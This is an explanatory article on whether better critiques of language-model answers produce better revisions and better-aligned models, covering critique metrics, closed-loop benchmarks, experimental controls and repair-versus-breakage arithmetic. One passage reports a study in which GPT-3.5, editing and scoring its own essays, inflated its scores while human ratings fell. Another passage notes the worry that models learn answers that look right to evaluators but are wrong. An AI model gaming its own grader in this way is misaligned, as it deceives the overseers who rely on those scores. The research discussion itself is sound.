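# Do better critiques lead to better revisions and better-aligned language models?

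## What is the claim, and how does a critique lead to a revised answer?

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a question or an instruction. Its first reply often has faults that a second attempt could correct. One way to improve the reply is for a person or a model to write a critique describing what is wrong and often how to fix it. A model then uses the critique to rewrite the reply. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, call this cycle a core mechanism in many of today's agents, the systems in which a language model works through a long task step by step.

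In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to confirm what seems obvious, that a better critique gives a better revision, and reported that it does. From this they drew the much larger conclusion that a good way of judging critiques could improve the alignment of existing models, meaning how well their behaviour fits what people want. Whether that follows depends on several steps that are easy to treat as one.

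### From answer to critique to revision

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model plans a day in San Francisco for someone who starts in the Castro at 9:00 and wants to meet two people. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes. Nancy is in Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30 minutes. The model's first plan gives Ronald 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy 10:50 to 11:20. A small critic model flagged that Ronald gets only 60 minutes. A much larger one flagged that error and also that Nancy's meeting starts before she is available.

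A revision that addresses both points could schedule Ronald from 9:30 to 10:45 and Nancy from 11:15 to 11:45. A revision that only lengthens Ronald's meeting and moves Nancy's 15 minutes later still fails, because Nancy's would start at 11:05, which is too early for her. The example comes from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in which a plan that breaks even one constraint scores zero.

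Three lines of notation describe the whole procedure:

y₀ = G(x)

c = C(x, y₀)

y₁ = R(x, y₀, c)

Here x is the question or instruction, along with any accompanying information. G is the generator, the model that writes the first answer, y₀. C is the critic, a model or a person, and c is the critique. R is the refiner, the model that writes the revised answer, y₁. The brackets show what each one reads. The critic reads the question and the first answer but never the revision, while the refiner reads the question, the first answer and the critique. Another round uses y₁ in place of y₀.

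The letters stand for jobs, and one model can do all of them. When the generator also acts as the critic and has no outside information, this is called self-critique. A critic that is less capable than the generator is called a weak critic. In either case the loop doesn't change the models themselves, so if the generator is asked for the same plan tomorrow without a critic, it is as likely as before to short-change Ronald.

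The refiner can also revise without a critique, y₁ = R(x, y₀), when it is told only to improve the answer. This no-critique baseline is important for interpreting the evidence, because some of the apparent effect of a critique may come from making a second attempt.

The loop is only a few years old in this form. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on human-written critiques of summaries and on summaries that people had rewritten in response. In one of their examples, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique objected that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary set it in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft. They also trained the same models to revise without a critique, to compare the two. That December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, in *Constitutional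 AI*, used the loop to make training material. They prompted a model to give harmful replies, had it criticise each reply under one of 16 written principles and rewrite it, and trained a model on the rewritten replies. A second stage of training used a model's choices between pairs of replies. Madaan and colleagues (2023) used no training. In their method, Self-Refine, a single model answers, comments on its answer and revises it, for as many rounds as the user likes. Yang and colleagues take their generator, critic and refiner from Self-Refine.

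### Training and judging

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a model does little except continue text. For example, it may follow a question about the capital of France with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples that developers pick for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce similar responses. Developers can use a revised answer as one of these responses by training the model on x paired with y₁, without the critique.

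Preference training uses comparisons instead. Each item of data is a question with two answers, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. A reward model turns many such comparisons into a scoring rule. It reads a question and an answer and gives out a number, r, and its training adjusts those numbers until they fit the recorded choices. The usual formula for the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

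P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. In reinforcement learning the model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. The loop supplies pairs for either method, with y₁ as the preferred answer and y₀ as the rejected one, provided that y₁ really is better.

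For some tasks, a program can settle that. Code either passes its tests or fails them, a maths problem may have a known result, and a few lines of code can compare the times in the meeting plan. *RubricHub* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can use such checks directly as the reward, but only when the task has a clear right answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation among the tasks that have none. Most of what people mean by alignment also lacks a clear right answer, so a unit test can't check, for example, whether a refusal was tactful.

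When no program can check an answer, another large language model (LLM) usually grades it. This model is called an LLM judge, and it needs no special training. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that gives the judge a question and two answers, with instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and to write a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. A judge can also score a single answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and the score can then serve as a reward in training.

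*Judging the Judges* (2026) calls LLM judging the dominant way to evaluate models, but its experiments show a drawback. Changing the judge while keeping the same rubric led to a meaningfully different trained model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the grader. The same concern applies to critique research, where an LLM judge often decides whether a revision is better, and that judge is sometimes the model that wrote the revision.

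### The claim and its three parts

Sun and colleagues built a method for scoring critiques, MetaCritique, which rates how much of a critique is true and how much of what a thorough critique would mention it covers. In their abstract they reported that "superior critiques judged by METACRITIQUE can lead to better refinements" and took this as a sign that the method "can potentially enhance the alignment of existing LLMs". In their introduction the word "potentially" is gone. By the conclusion alignment has gone too, and the hope is a vaguer one of improving generative AI. The wording wobbles, then, but the inference is the same each time, from better revisions to better models. It contains three separate claims:

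1. With the same question, first answer and refiner, a better critique gives a better revision.
2. A model that trains on such revisions gives better answers by itself, with no critique to read.
3. The model that comes out of this training is better aligned.

The 2024 experiment tested only whether better critiques lead to better revisions. GPT-4 revised answers once with the better of two critiques and once with the worse, and GPT-4 and human judges compared the results. Nobody trained a model on the revised answers.

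The claim that better critiques lead to better revisions can be tested only if critique quality is measured separately from the revision. If a better critique just means one that produces a better revision, the claim is true by definition. Standalone critique quality is what someone can measure before the revision exists, from the question, the answer and the critique alone. Critique utility is how much the critique improves the answer when a given refiner uses it. A critique can have higher standalone quality than another without having higher utility. For example, the larger critic's note on the meeting plan is better by any standalone measure, but if the refiner fixes Ronald's meeting and overlooks the remark about Nancy, both critiques lead to the same failed plan.

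Training on revisions can go wrong in new ways. A revision can improve on the first answer and still be bad. For example, a judge would probably prefer the plan that gives Ronald his 75 minutes and sends the visitor to Nancy at 11:05 to the original. It would then enter a DPO dataset as the preferred answer, and the model would learn from a plan that doesn't work. Even if the revision is sound, the model might learn to check each meeting against the time it needs, or it might learn only what finished plans tend to look like. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) rightly separates the effect of critiques from the effect of training. It first measures what critiques do for a model whose parameters stay frozen, then tests in a separate experiment whether training can build the gain into the model.

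Studies measure alignment differently, so a claim that critiques improve it should name the measure. Jin and colleagues report alignment results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows the instructions in its prompt. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with two models at once and pick the more helpful or the more harmless reply. Sun and colleagues revised answers from tasks in question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another), where better mostly means more accurate and more complete. A gain on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a gain on another, and can come at its expense. When Bai and colleagues scored successive revisions, harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell.

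### Why the claim matters

If better critiques lead to better revisions, then improving the critic improves the final answers. A developer could also choose between two critics by scoring their critiques, without generating and grading every revision. If training carries this improvement into the model's first answers, the benefit is larger still, because the critic is needed only during training. Users would then get the better answer without waiting for a critique and revision.

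The other reason is supervision. Training on human feedback works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones, and judging a long program or an obscure fact takes more time and expertise than most evaluators have. Saunders and colleagues worried that a model might then learn to write answers that look right to the evaluator but are wrong in ways the evaluator misses. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise models on work that people struggle to check. Critiques are a natural candidate because it is easier to confirm a fault that someone has pointed out than to find it, and people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries they were checking. Bai and colleagues also hoped that models could help supervise models, but they cautioned that this automates decisions further and may hide how they were made.

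Jin and colleagues reverse the arrangement and have the weaker model write the critique. Most methods for supervising a strong model with a weak one require the weak model to supply correct labels or final verdicts, which is hard when the task is too difficult for it. Writing a useful critique takes less ability. The weak model can flag a missing condition, a boundary case that needs checking or a reply that should be safer, and the stronger model can work out the rest using its own knowledge. People often do the same with chatbots, giving useful feedback on answers they could not have written.

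Jin and colleagues state that this arrangement requires critiques not to mislead. That condition is hard to meet because a critic that can't solve the problem will struggle to tell whether its objections are sound. The refiner therefore has to do some of the filtering, by acting on good advice and rejecting bad advice.

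## How can the quality of a critique be measured?

Evaluators have to read a critique alongside the answer and check its points to measure its standalone quality. For its utility, they have to give it to a refiner and see whether the answer improves.

Researchers who judged critiques by their text alone used to rely on human graders or ask GPT-4 for a score out of seven. Human graders are expensive, and a score alone doesn't show how GPT-4 reached it. Sun and colleagues designed MetaCritique to replace the score with a count of individual points that anyone can check.

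### MetaCritique, step by step

GPT-4 carries out the whole evaluation in three steps. It first writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the model's answer, to use as references. The reference critique stands in for an ideal one, and its prompt contains only the question and the model's answer. If GPT-4 misses a fault in the model's answer when writing this critique, no other critique will get credit for pointing it out.

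GPT-4 then splits both critiques into atomic information units, or AIUs, the smallest statements that make sense by themselves. In one example from the prompt, a critique of an answer that recommended flour for sweetening bread becomes four units: the answer defies common sense, flour on bread wouldn't sweeten it, the right choice is powdered sugar, and sugar is sweet.

In the last step, GPT-4 checks the units. For precision, it reads the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, then marks each unit of the critique true or false and explains why. For recall, it checks whether the critique being evaluated states or implies each unit of the reference critique.

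precision = true units in the critique / all units in the critique

recall = reference units that the critique covers / all reference units

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a critique contains 8 units, of which 6 are true, and covers 4 of the 10 units in the reference critique. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, its recall is 4/10, or 0.40, and its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.40 / 1.15, or 0.52. F1 is closer to the lower score than the ordinary average, 0.575, so a critic gains little by making only one safe remark or by listing every possible fault.

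The weakness of counting is that every unit gets equal weight, even when only one matters. In a worked example from Sun and colleagues, the question says that Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and asks which one. The answer is Nick, but the model chose Kevin. A critique by Vicuna-33B, an open model, called this answer correct and asked for a clearer explanation. Five of its seven units were true, but the only one that mattered, the claim that the answer was correct, was false. The critique also covered two of the five reference units, which gives an F1 of 20/39, or 0.51 (the paper prints 10/39, apparently a slip). This is almost the same score as in the invented example above, even though the critique would encourage a trusting refiner to polish the explanation and keep the wrong option.

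Giving every unit equal weight also rewards padding. If the critic with 6 true units out of 8 adds two true platitudes, its precision rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Weighting units by importance would help, but importance is harder to judge than truth. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), a study of paper reviewing, found that agreement between judges was 0.74 on whether a criticism was valid and 0.52 on whether it was material.

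### How far to trust a standalone score

Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique on 100 question-answer pairs from 16 public datasets. Each pair came with one critique by a person and two by models. Two postgraduate students did the checking that GPT-4 normally does, labelling every unit true or false, covered or not covered, and a third student settled their disagreements. GPT-4 agreed with the final labels on 85 to 89% of units. Another student agreed with them about as often on a sample of 100 units. Without a reference answer written in advance, GPT-4's accuracy in checking the truth of model-written critiques fell from 88% to 81%.

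On model-written critiques, MetaCritique's F1 had a correlation of 0.886 with the scores computed from the students' labels, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for a plain GPT-4 rating was 0.390. On human-written critiques, the correlations were 0.841 for MetaCritique and 0.508 for the GPT-4 rating.

The comparison favours MetaCritique, though, because the students never judged a critique from scratch. They labelled units that GPT-4 had extracted, using references that GPT-4 had written, and the same F1 formula turned their labels into scores. The plain rating did worse, but it was produced without knowledge of that formula. So the 0.886 mainly confirms that GPT-4 can do the final checking step about as well as a student. It doesn't establish that F1 matches what people mean by a good critique. Human raters gave the references about 6.5 out of 7, but an excellent reference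 can still leave out much of what a good critic might raise.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the general idea. The researchers labelled 49 model-written critiques, each comparing two answers to the same question, as sound or unsound, and tested several automatic ways to recover those labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 36 of the 49 when asked directly whether each critique was sound. It was right on 45 when it instead extracted the main points of the critique and of a reference critique and computed an F1 score from the matches. The same change raised GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, from 24 to 42. The sample is small, but the gaps are wide, and the reference critiques were written by people. Including minor points in the match lowered Gemini's result to 42, so leaving them out may help, but a difference of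 three critiques is too small to be sure.

The two F1 scores measure different things. In MetaCritique, a true point that nobody else thought of still counts towards precision, because GPT-4 checks it against the question and the reference answer, whereas a score based on matching counts that point against the critique unless the human critic also made it. Scores also depend heavily on the matching rule. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic whose F1 against human critiques averaged only 19%. Yet under a rule that considers only core arguments, about 83% of its critiques with a correct verdict agreed well enough with the human ones to count as reliable. Such scores are mainly useful for ranking critics under the same rule.

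Recall is the weaker half of either score because it depends on what one reference happens to mention. Sun and colleagues concede that it suits creative tasks badly, because a short story can be improved in more ways than any reference could list. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) widens the reference for creative writing by merging three annotators' assessments into a checklist, then matches a critique's points to it one by one. This helps, but a good suggestion still gets no credit if none of the three annotators made it. Experts can instead rate every point directly, though this is hard to repeat for every new critic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated each criticism in reviews of papers from Nature-family journals on three dimensions.

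Asking a judge to compare the whole critique with a reference takes less work but introduces other biases. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) fixes the reference critique at a score of 8 and has GPT-4.1 score other critiques relative to it. GPT-4.1 tended to give higher scores to longer, more elaborate critiques.

Even an F1 score computed without error would not show which critiques help a refiner most. By the students' labels, critiques written by people and by models both averaged an F1 of 58.2%, but the human critiques had about 3 units and 85% precision, while the model critiques had about 8 units and 71% precision. Whether a refiner does better with a short, mostly accurate critique or a long one with more errors depends on how well it can tell which points to ignore, and that can't be determined from the critique alone.

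### RealCritic's closed loop

CriticBench, an older benchmark, uses maths problems with known answers to grade critiques with little effort. The critic writes an analysis of a solution and then judges it correct or wrong, and the critique counts as good if that verdict is right.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, also had graduate students in science and engineering read the analyses, for critiques of solutions to 100 maths problems. Their text reports that about 30% of low-quality critiques passed as high-quality, but their table gives different figures. Of all the critiques, 30.1% were low-quality, and 26.0% were low-quality with a correct verdict. So about 86% of the low-quality critiques passed, and about 32% of the critiques that passed were low-quality. They probably meant the 32%, which is also the safer figure because it covers only critiques with correct verdicts.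 When the verdict was wrong, the students marked a critique as low-quality only if its analysis contradicted its verdict, so a critique that consistently defended a wrong solution would have counted as high-quality.

The same thing happens when a critic only has to choose the better of two answers. Wang and colleagues found that leading models gave flawed critiques for 20 to 30% of their correct choices. In one example, a model correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution but said both were factually correct, although the human critic had found errors in the second.

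RealCritic judges a critique by the correction it leads to, rather than by its verdict on the solution. The model receives a problem and a solution, and criticises the solution step by step until it finds an error. It then keeps the steps before the error and rewrites the rest. Its score is the share of corrected solutions that end in the right answer. Tang and colleagues call this a closed loop because the result of the correction is used to assess the critique.

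The benchmark has 2,093 problems in maths and science, and about half of the supplied solutions are already right, so a model that changed nothing would score around 50%. Among the six models tested, all from 2024, GPT-4o scored 55.1% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 65.6%. In a separate test on the models' own solutions, o1-mini gained 3.3 percentage points over its first attempts, while the other five models lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points.

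It isn't clear how much of this score reflects skill at critique, because the same model also writes the correction. A model could ignore the supplied solution, work out the answer from scratch and still score well. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt to prevent this, and in a manual check of 100 outputs, 98% followed the required procedure. But this only confirms that the model wrote a critique before the correction, and the correction may not have needed it. GPT-4o got 58.6% of the problems right by solving them directly, slightly more than when it had someone else's solution to criticise.

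### Critique utility

Most writing has no final answer to check, so the revision has to be compared with the original. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, define critique utility as the probability that a revision written with the critique is preferred to the first answer. In the notation used earlier, for a critique c of an answer y₀ to a question x,

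CU(c) = P(y₁ preferred to y₀), where y₁ = R(x, y₀, c)

A refiner writes something different on each attempt, so they estimate this probability from M revisions:

CU(c) ≈ (PS₁ + PS₂ + … + PS_M) / M

PS, the preference score of a single revision, is 1 if a judge prefers the revision to the first answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the first answer. To produce rewards for training critics, Yu and colleagues sampled five revisions per critique. If three win, one ties and one loses, the critique's utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.7. An LLM judge compared each revision with the first answer twice, swapping their order the second time, because judges tend to favour one position.

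Utility depends on the refiner R as well as on the critique c. The same critique can have a utility of 0.9 with one refiner and 0.6 with another, so a utility figure means little if the refiner isn't named. Utility also depends on the judge, for the reasons that apply to any LLM judge.

The formula also counts every win equally, whatever its size. If every revision of the San Francisco plan fixed Ronald's meeting but not Nancy's, the critique could have a utility of 1.0 even though none of the revised plans worked. Grading with a checklist is one way to avoid this problem. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) grades answers to 1,000 problems, many of them open-ended, against an average of about ten yes-or-no items per problem. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the items and found 96% appropriate. Grading an answer before and after revision shows which faults were fixed and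 which remain.

An average can also hide how often a critic makes answers worse. A critic with six wins and four losses has a utility of 0.6, the same as one with two wins and eight ties, even though only the first made any answers worse. *CriticGen* (2026) therefore reports the outcomes separately. Its critic improved 73% of answers, left 20% unchanged and made 7% worse, while the weakest model in the comparison improved 57% and made 27% worse.

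### Good critiques that fail and poor ones that get credit

Scoring a critique on its own doesn't measure whether the refiner can act on it. Yu and colleagues had people compare their trained critic with three others, first on the critiques and then on the revisions that a small model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, made from them. People preferred the trained critic's critiques by 8.5, 31 and 50.5 percentage points, and the resulting revisions by 20.5, 22.5 and 19.5 points. The other three critics differed greatly in how good their critiques looked, but their critiques led to revisions of similar quality. Judging by the reasons people gave, the critic that lost by only 8.5 points on critiques tended to be thorough but vague about what to change.

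A model may fail to correct its answer even when the critique is right. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) measures how often critiques are right separately from how often they lead to corrections, using models that review one another's maths. Suppose a reviewer flags 50 answers and 40 of them are wrong, for a precision of 0.80. If the solver then corrects 10 of those 40, the repair rate among correctly flagged answers is 0.25. Neither number can be calculated from the other. The repair rate may be low because the solver misunderstood the critiques, rejected them, or tried to follow them and failed, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

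Utility has the opposite problem, because it attributes everything the refiner does to the critique. A utility of 0.5 means that the revisions are no better than the originals on balance. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the refiners scored 0.726 when they revised their answers without a critique, and between 0.636 and 0.758 with critiques from the five small critic models before training. Most of the apparent benefit of the critiques in those figures comes from making a second attempt, and some of the critiques led to worse revisions than no critique did.

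In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly on writing tasks. Revising with their trained critic's critiques raised the average score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revising with no critique and 0.55 for revising with a critique written for a different answer. The critiques therefore added 1.81 points over revising without one, and ignoring that baseline would overstate their effect by about half.

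How often a bad critique gets undeserved credit probably depends on the task. *Critique-RL* (2025) examines 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. GPT-4o, given the correct solutions, rated 93.3% of them high-quality, so about 40 got credit they didn't deserve. That error rate is tolerable, but it comes from a trained critic and from tasks with definite answers, where a refiner is less likely to succeed by luck than when it only has to make an essay slightly better.

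The two kinds of measure fail in different ways, so it makes sense to report both. Li and colleagues reported both for several critics. The critic that agreed best with human critiques also produced the largest gains when two other models used its critiques to revise answers in maths, coding and open-ended tasks. This is some evidence that standalone scores reflect how much critiques help revision, at least when people write the reference critiques.

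Kim and colleagues combine the two in a single score, TAIScore. An LLM judge reads the question, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the refiner followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved and whether everything stayed faithful to the original instruction, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. A second judge from a different company picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, so the ranking doesn't depend solely on the choice of judge. The score catches critiques that the refiner ignored or followed to no effect. But the judge never sees a revision written without the critique, so it has to guess what the refiner would have changed anyway.

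## What evidence would show that better critiques cause better revisions?

Good critiques and good revisions can occur together without one causing the other, because an easy question makes it easier both for a critic to find faults and for a refiner to fix them. A study that compared critique scores with revision scores across many different answers would probably find a correlation even if the refiner had never read the critiques.

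### The ideal experiment

The way around this is to change the critique and keep everything else the same. Someone scores two critiques of one answer before any revision exists, so that "better" means higher standalone quality. The same refiner, with the same instructions, then revises the answer several times with each critique. If S is the score of a revision, c₊ the better critique and c₋ the worse one, then

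effect = average S(R(x, y₀, c₊)) − average S(R(x, y₀, c₋))

and the experiment repeats this over many questions.

In the San Francisco example, c₋ could be the note that Ronald gets only 60 minutes, and c₊ could be the same note with an added sentence saying that Nancy isn't free until 11:15. Suppose 40 of 100 revised plans meet every constraint with the shorter note and 70 of 100 do with the longer one. Chance aside, the added sentence must have caused the improvement, because nothing else changed.

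Researchers usually take the two critiques from different critics instead. This is easier, but critiques from different models also differ in length, tone and how often they state the right answer. Sun and colleagues used this method in their 2024 test, and their prompt also told the refiner to address every issue in the critique and incorporate every suggestion. A refiner given those instructions depends more on the critique than one that can reject bad advice, so the test may make critique quality look more important than it is in ordinary use.

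### Other reasons a revision might be better

Comparing revisions based on two different critiques controls for the benefit of a second attempt, since both revisions are second attempts. Many studies instead compare the revision with the first answer, so several things besides the critique could explain any improvement, including the second attempt itself.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
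| Any second attempt helps | Revise with no critique |
| Any request to improve helps | Revise with one general critique, the same for every answer |
| The critique's style or length prompts a fuller rewrite | Revise with a critique of a different answer |
| The model did more computation | Spend the same budget on fresh attempts |
| The critic gave away the answer | Mask the answer in the critique |
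| The judge shares the critic's tastes | Use human ratings or checkable answers |
| The grading program can read the revision but not the first answer | Compare only answers it can read both times |

A no-critique baseline can show that most of an improvement comes from something other than the critiques. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, make eight attempts at each maths problem, refine each attempt over four rounds and take a vote. It got 58.0% right on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrefined attempts. Without the critique step, the same process still got 55.6%, so the critiques account for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained.

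The baseline also has to be fair. A refiner trained only with critiques may do badly without them simply because the situation is unfamiliar. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by training their models to refine both with and without critiques.

A general critique tests whether simply urging the model to improve is enough. Kim and colleagues gave every answer the same request for more correctness, clarity and relevance, and the revisions gained 1.01 points, hardly more than revisions made with no critique. Critiques written for other answers, which keep the critic's usual style but aren't relevant, did no better. Most of the gain from the matching critiques must therefore come from their comments on the particular answer.

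#### Extra computation

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model. A developer could instead use those calls to generate seven independent answers and keep the most common one, which often works well for maths.

To make this comparison fair, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counted every token (the short pieces of text that models write in), including those in the critiques. It measured how voting's accuracy rises with the number of attempts, then used that curve to find the accuracy at the same number of tokens as Self-Refine. On grade-school maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model using Self-Refine got 72.0% right and wrote 1,784 tokens per question. A single sampled attempt got 70.1% with 297 tokens, so the critiques seem to have helped a little, but voting with 1,784 tokens got 78.3%. Across three model sizes and two benchmarks, Self-Refine scored 3.6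 to 6.3 points below voting, and three of the six gaps were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The equal-budget comparison matters most to someone choosing how to run a model, because a critique can improve a revision and still be a poor use of computation. The no-critique baseline matters most for judging whether critiques work at all. Studies also differ in what they hold equal. Bilal and colleagues matched the number of attempts but, as they acknowledge, not total computation, which was far higher for their method. Voting needs answers that can be counted, so for summaries Saunders and colleagues had the model write eight and pick the one it rated best.

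#### Critiques that give away the answer

One of the artificial tasks in Saunders and colleagues' study was addition. A model asked for 505,579 + 900,050 answered 1,505,629. A correct critique in this task identifies the wrong digit and gives the right one, here a 4 in place of the first 5, so the refiner can fix the sum without doing any arithmetic.

The critique did cause the improvement in this case. But the improvement shows that the critic can do addition, and a critic that can solve the problem could have answered it directly. Giving away the answer therefore makes critiques look more useful than they will be on problems the critic can't solve, which are the ones that matter for scalable oversight.

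The risk of leaking the answer is greatest when the critic has been given it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave their critic the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. They instructed it not to reveal the answer and used a program to replace the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it still appeared. But the critic could still draw on the solution, and the intermediate steps stayed in, so a refiner might have had only the last line of a calculation left to do.

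Jiang and colleagues also tested a very short critique, "The answer is wrong!" This is a useful control because it gives the refiner the verdict without an explanation, so any further gain from a full critique must come from the explanation. On a multiple-choice question, the verdict alone helps by ruling out one option.

#### Judges and grading programs

If one model writes the critiques, makes the revisions and scores them, the scores can rise without the text getting better. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of GPT-3.5 commented on and scored them. Human raters scored the essays using the same rubric. The model's scores ended up well above the human scores, which fell in the last round.

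A third copy of GPT-3.5 marked each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to those of the human raters. So a judge should at least not see the critique. Hiding the critique may not be enough, because *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that models tend to favour text in their own style. But a model may also give its own work a high score because the work is good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with trusted judgements and treats only the excess as bias.

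Human ratings are the usual remedy, but Saunders and colleagues' raters agreed on only about 75% of comparisons between answers. The researchers also warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. People rating revisions should therefore compare them without knowing which critique led to which revision, and preferably without reading either critique.

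Checkable answers avoid matters of taste, but a program still has to find the answer in the text. If a model runs out of space before stating its result, the program marks the attempt wrong, and a second attempt that states the same result looks like a successful correction. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) showed that this is a serious problem for studies of self-correction. With the same models and tasks, changing the prompt affected how often the program could read the answers and turned an apparent loss from revision into an apparent gain. In a smaller check on two much larger models, revision seemed to raise scores by as much as 27.5 points. Among the answers that the program could read both times, the net gain was zero in all five tests.

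### When does revision pay?

A critique can lead a refiner to correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. For tasks with right and wrong answers, counting both kinds of change shows when the corrections outnumber the new errors.

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the repair rate and b the breakage rate. The wrong answers make up a share 1 − a, and revision corrects a fraction r of them. The right answers make up a share a, and revision spoils a fraction b of those. So the change in accuracy is

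gain = (1 − a)r − ab

and revision pays only if

r / b > a / (1 − a)

Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are right and the repair rate is 0.30, so revision corrects 6 of the 20 wrong answers. If the breakage rate is 0.05, revision also spoils 4 of the 80 right answers, for a net gain of 2 points. If the breakage rate is 0.10, it spoils 8, for a net loss of 2 points. For accuracy to improve in this example, the repair rate has to be more than four times the breakage rate, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

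Reitich (2026) derives the same rule in *Correction and Corruption* and points out how steeply the required ratio rises with the accuracy of the first answers. The ratio r/b has to exceed 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a breakage rate of 6% spoils more answers than there are errors to fix, so accuracy would fall even if every error were repaired. A critic and refiner that improve accuracy on hard questions can therefore reduce it on easy ones, even if their repair and breakage rates stay the same.

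The rule also gives a way to compare two critiques. At 80% accuracy, lowering the breakage rate by 1 point is worth as much as raising the repair rate by 4. A critic that rarely faults correct answers could therefore be more valuable than one that catches more errors. A high repair rate alone is weak evidence that a critique helps. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods that self-corrected often had lower final accuracy than others.

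Total scores before and after revision don't show how often revision corrects wrong answers or how often it spoils right ones. In one published test that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 maths answers right before revising them and 183 after. It might have corrected none of its 9 wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, or corrected all 9 and spoiled 17. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they record each answer before and after revision. Jiang and colleagues send only wrong answers back for revision, so their breakage rate is zero by design and accuracy can't fall. This design is fine for studying repair, but outside an experiment nobody has an answer key to pick out the wrong answers.

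With several rounds of revision, the same two rates set a limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats them as constant from round to round. Accuracy then stops changing when repairs and breakages balance, which happens at

a = r / (r + b)

With r = 0.30, this is about 86% if b = 0.05 and 75% if b = 0.10. A model that starts at 80% would rise slowly towards 86% in the first case and fall towards 75% in the second, and more rounds would not take it past those limits.

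### Detection and repair

The repair rate mixes the work of the critic with that of the refiner. If the refiner leaves an answer alone unless the critic flags it, the two come apart neatly:

r = (share of wrong answers flagged) × (share of those that the refiner fixes)

Suppose a better critic flags 90% of wrong answers and a worse one flags 60%. If the refiner fixes only 20% of the flagged answers, switching to the better critic raises the share of wrong answers fixed from 12% to 18%, or 6 points. If the refiner fixes 70% of them, the share rises from 42% to 63%, or 21 points. The same improvement in the critic produces a gain three and a half times as large with the more capable refiner.

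The breakage rate splits in the same way:

b = (share of right answers wrongly flagged) × (share of those that the refiner spoils)

If a critic wrongly flags 10% of right answers and the refiner spoils half of those, the breakage rate is 0.05. If the critic catches more errors only by flagging more answers overall, its false alarms might double to 20% and the breakage rate to 0.10. With 80% of first answers right, the extra breakages lower accuracy by 4 points. The extra detection raises it by 1.2 points with the weaker refiner and 4.2 with the stronger one. The "better" critic therefore lowers accuracy by 2.8 points with the weaker refiner and raises it by only 0.2 with the stronger one.

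Differences of this size are hard to detect. Mirzaei calculates that a test with 150 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 5 or 6 points or more. A study that small would probably miss a true gain of 4.2 points and would almost certainly miss one of 1.2. A small study that finds no significant difference between two critics therefore doesn't show that critique quality is irrelevant.

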